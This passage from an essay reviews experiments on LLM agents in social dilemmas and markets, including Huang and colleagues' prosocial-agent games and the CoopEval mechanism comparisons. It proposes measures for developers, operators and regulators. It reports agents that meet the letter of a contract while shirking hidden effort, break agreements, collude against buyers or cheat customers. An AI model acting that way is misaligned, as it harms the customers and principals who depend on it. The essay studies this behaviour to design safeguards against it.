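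The assumption fails if the mechanism can observe everything relevant or make unlimited payments for the right outcome. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more general objection in 1999, arguing that people who can predict their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate can write a contract about payoffs without describing every event. Other economists have doubted that people can do either so reliably. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, says that "no common mechanism" can remove the loss, while another version says "no realistic mechanism". Neither phrase means that every possible mechanism fails.

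Agents with a large enough λ can reach the best outcome without help from the contract. If a seller under-treats a customer with a big problem, the seller gains 4 and the customer loses 10, so the total falls by 6. The seller's V changes by 4 − 6λ, which is negative if λ is above two thirds, so such a seller is honest even without inspections.

### Hidden effort and a shared lake

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set of games, two agents faced a prisoner's dilemma and also chose how much effort to put in. A contract could require them to cooperate but could not cover effort. Some agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the pair's total payoff, and some had neither instruction. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total.

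| Contract | Selfish agents | Agents with no added goal | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Written but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents followed the letter of enforced contracts, cooperating 82% of the time but often with low effort. As the theory predicts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract shrank from 60 percentage points to 16 when there was no hidden effort. The remaining gap could be due to chance.

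The middle column fits less easily with the paper's conclusion that developers must build prosocial agents. Agents with no added goal did almost as well as prosocial ones once they had a written agreement, even though nobody enforced it and it couldn't mention effort. One of the published prompts tells agents to honour their commitment, which may explain part of this. A willingness to keep the spirit of a promise may sometimes be enough when a contract is incomplete.

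In another set of games, five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Prosocial groups caught about 120 tons more in total than selfish ones, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. An unenforced agreement added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 tons when the fish grew at a constant rate, because agents set catch limits too low and seldom revised them.

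The prosocial agents' prompt defined each agent's reward as the group's total catch. For example, if an agent caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. This makes the group's catch the agent's own goal, so it never has to weigh its principal's interests against anyone else's. The results show how well a group does when all its members pursue the total, but they are less informative about an agent that has to make money for its principal and also cares about other people.

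### Can prosocial agents be undercut?

In the theory, every agent has the same λ. Huang and colleagues prove that in a strict dilemma, everyone earns more if all agents cooperate than if all defect, but a cooperative agent is still not protected from a selfish one.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever its partner does, so selection would remove the cooperators, as it removed the altruists in Chassang's farming game.

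Honest sellers can also lose on price. In Erlei and Meub's market, a cheat can charge 3 and still profit, while an honest seller who charged the same would lose 1 per customer. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it has a fixed set of agents and no customers who can go elsewhere.

So the theorem still holds under competition, but its remedy may not last. Huang and colleagues warn that even one defecting agent can cause collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before working together. This resembles the norm enforcement among Chassang's farms, and it also depends on agents being able to see one another's real principles.

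### Getting selfish agents to cooperate

If prosocial agents can't protect themselves, rules that make selfish agents cooperate become more attractive. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules in *CoopEval*. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just described. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

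In the repeated game, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. If an agent's partner never forgives a defection, the agent can expect a payoff of 2 per round by cooperating, or 10 in total. If it defects at once, it gets 3 in the first round and can expect 4 from all later rounds combined, or 7 in total.

With reputation, agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners. With mediation, an agent could let a third party choose its move. The mediator might cooperate if both players had delegated and defect if only one had, so that nobody could exploit an agent for delegating.

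With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives payoffs after models that earned more had spread at the expense of the others.

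| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.321 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. When one of these mechanisms was in place, selection favoured models that cooperated. These rules offer some protection against the problem in the last section's evolutionary models, at least when agents can choose only from a short list of existing models.

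The average can be high even when the split is uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues call Claude "overly nice" in some of these games.

The ranking may also depend on details. In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, but everyone could also keep defecting under any of them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation did badly because agents had to interpret long histories without an agreed norm for judging them, whereas a contract states what each action will cost.

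### A social dilemma is not a market

In these dilemmas, everyone affected by the game is a player, and they all gain if they all cooperate. In a Cournot market, two sellers "cooperate" by restricting output at the expense of buyers, who are not players. The monopoly outcome would still score 1 on the CoopEval scale, and the competitive outcome 0. Repetition and enforceable side payments would help the sellers keep the price high, which is why Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion.

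Huang and colleagues' formula has the same weakness if W leaves out the buyers. Two sellers with λ = 1 would each value the other's profit half as much as their own, so they would charge more than selfish sellers.

Markets also let people choose their partners. The players in these dilemmas couldn't leave for someone who offered a lower price, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooperative agents would keep their customers. Its contracts worked so well partly because the program running the game had an exact record of what each player had done. To enforce a contract for honest car repairs, someone would have to find out whether the repair was necessary.

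### Using rules and values together

Market rules might reduce how much agents need to care about customers, and agents' concern for customers might reduce how strict the rules need to be. Suppose inspectors catch one in four cases of under-treatment and fine the seller 8. The expected fine of 2 lowers the seller's gain from cheating from 4 to 2, so a selfish seller still profits by cheating. But a seller who gives the customer's loss of 10 at least 20% of its full weight will now stay honest, whereas without inspections the seller would have to give it at least 40%.

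The fine also helps honest sellers compete. Half of all customers have big problems, so the fine raises a cheat's average cost per customer from 2 to 3. An honest seller's cost is still 4, so the cheat's advantage falls from 2 to 1. A fine too weak to deter selfish sellers can still keep considerate ones in business for longer.

This argument has little direct support so far. Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosocial agents can substitute for each other when a contract covers everything, and complement each other when it doesn't. But in their games with hidden effort, prosocial agents reached the best outcome almost every time without a contract, so adding one had almost nothing to improve. Rules should matter more when considerate and selfish agents compete for the same customers. The lake experiment included mixed groups, but its main results compare groups with only one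 kind of agent, and it had no customers.

### What developers could do

Developers could test their agents in groups as well as alone, because an agent's behavior and success can depend on the others. Collusion, for example, can't appear in a test with one seller. In one of CoopEval's games with contracts, the small model Qwen3-30B did second best in an equal mix of models but second worst after selection had changed the mix. A useful test would vary the share of selfish rivals, let customers leave, hide some of the quality from them, and record what happens to customers and outsiders. Nobody has yet shown that such a test predicts how agents behave in a real market.

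They could also make clear whom the agent should care about. The Cournot example shows why a seller's agent should give weight to buyers and not only to other sellers. That recommendation comes from theory, and the experiments on prosocial sellers haven't compared the two kinds of instruction.

### What marketplace operators could do

A market operator controls what buyers and sellers can see. Customers in Erlei's study moved to considerate agents when they could see the agents' real goals, which supports showing customers verified information about a seller's agent. But showing agents a longer history can reduce cooperation, as it did in CoopEval. Sellers may also need to see less, since hiding rivals' prices in Bichler and colleagues' markets brought prices closer to the competitive level.

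Operators can also enforce rules and announce that they will. In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues gave one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, the same agreement with and without a statement that it would be enforced. With the statement, violations fell from 27% to 4% in two-player games but only from 85% to 51% in the lake, so announcing enforcement does not replace enforcing the rules.

Another possibility is to let traders cancel a deal they consider unfair. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, fair-minded competitors can affect the price only if they have the power to punish. For AI agents this is only a theoretical argument, since they may not have the aversion to unfair treatment that the theory assumes.

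Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each set of rules, like the model cards that describe AI models. The card would list what the rules guarantee in theory, how well they worked in tests and what went wrong. It would help operators compare rules, though there is no evidence yet that it would change which ones they choose.

### What regulators could do

Regulators could make someone liable when an agent cheats a customer. The best evidence for this approach comes from Erlei and Meub's one-round markets, where liability brought in every customer, whatever the sellers' goals. Liability was enforced automatically in those markets, so sellers had to solve the customer's problem. A real customer has to discover the failure and prove it. It is debatable whether the developer or the business should pay. One reason to hold the business responsible is that it writes the prompt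 and can delete a considerate instruction. A developer that trained the agent to deceive customers would share the blame.

Public money could pay for good conduct that competition would otherwise drive out. In the emissions-test example, a strict garage loses 2 per test once lenient rivals have cut their fees to cost. A payment of 2 for each strict test would cover that loss and prevent 8 of harm to the public. The payer would have to check that the tests were strict, or lenient garages would claim the money too.

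The nearest experimental support comes from CoopEval's contracts, which also rewarded costly cooperation. But the players funded those payments themselves, and a program verified every action. A regulator could start with a trial that gives only some sellers the payment, while inspectors secretly send both groups cars that should fail.
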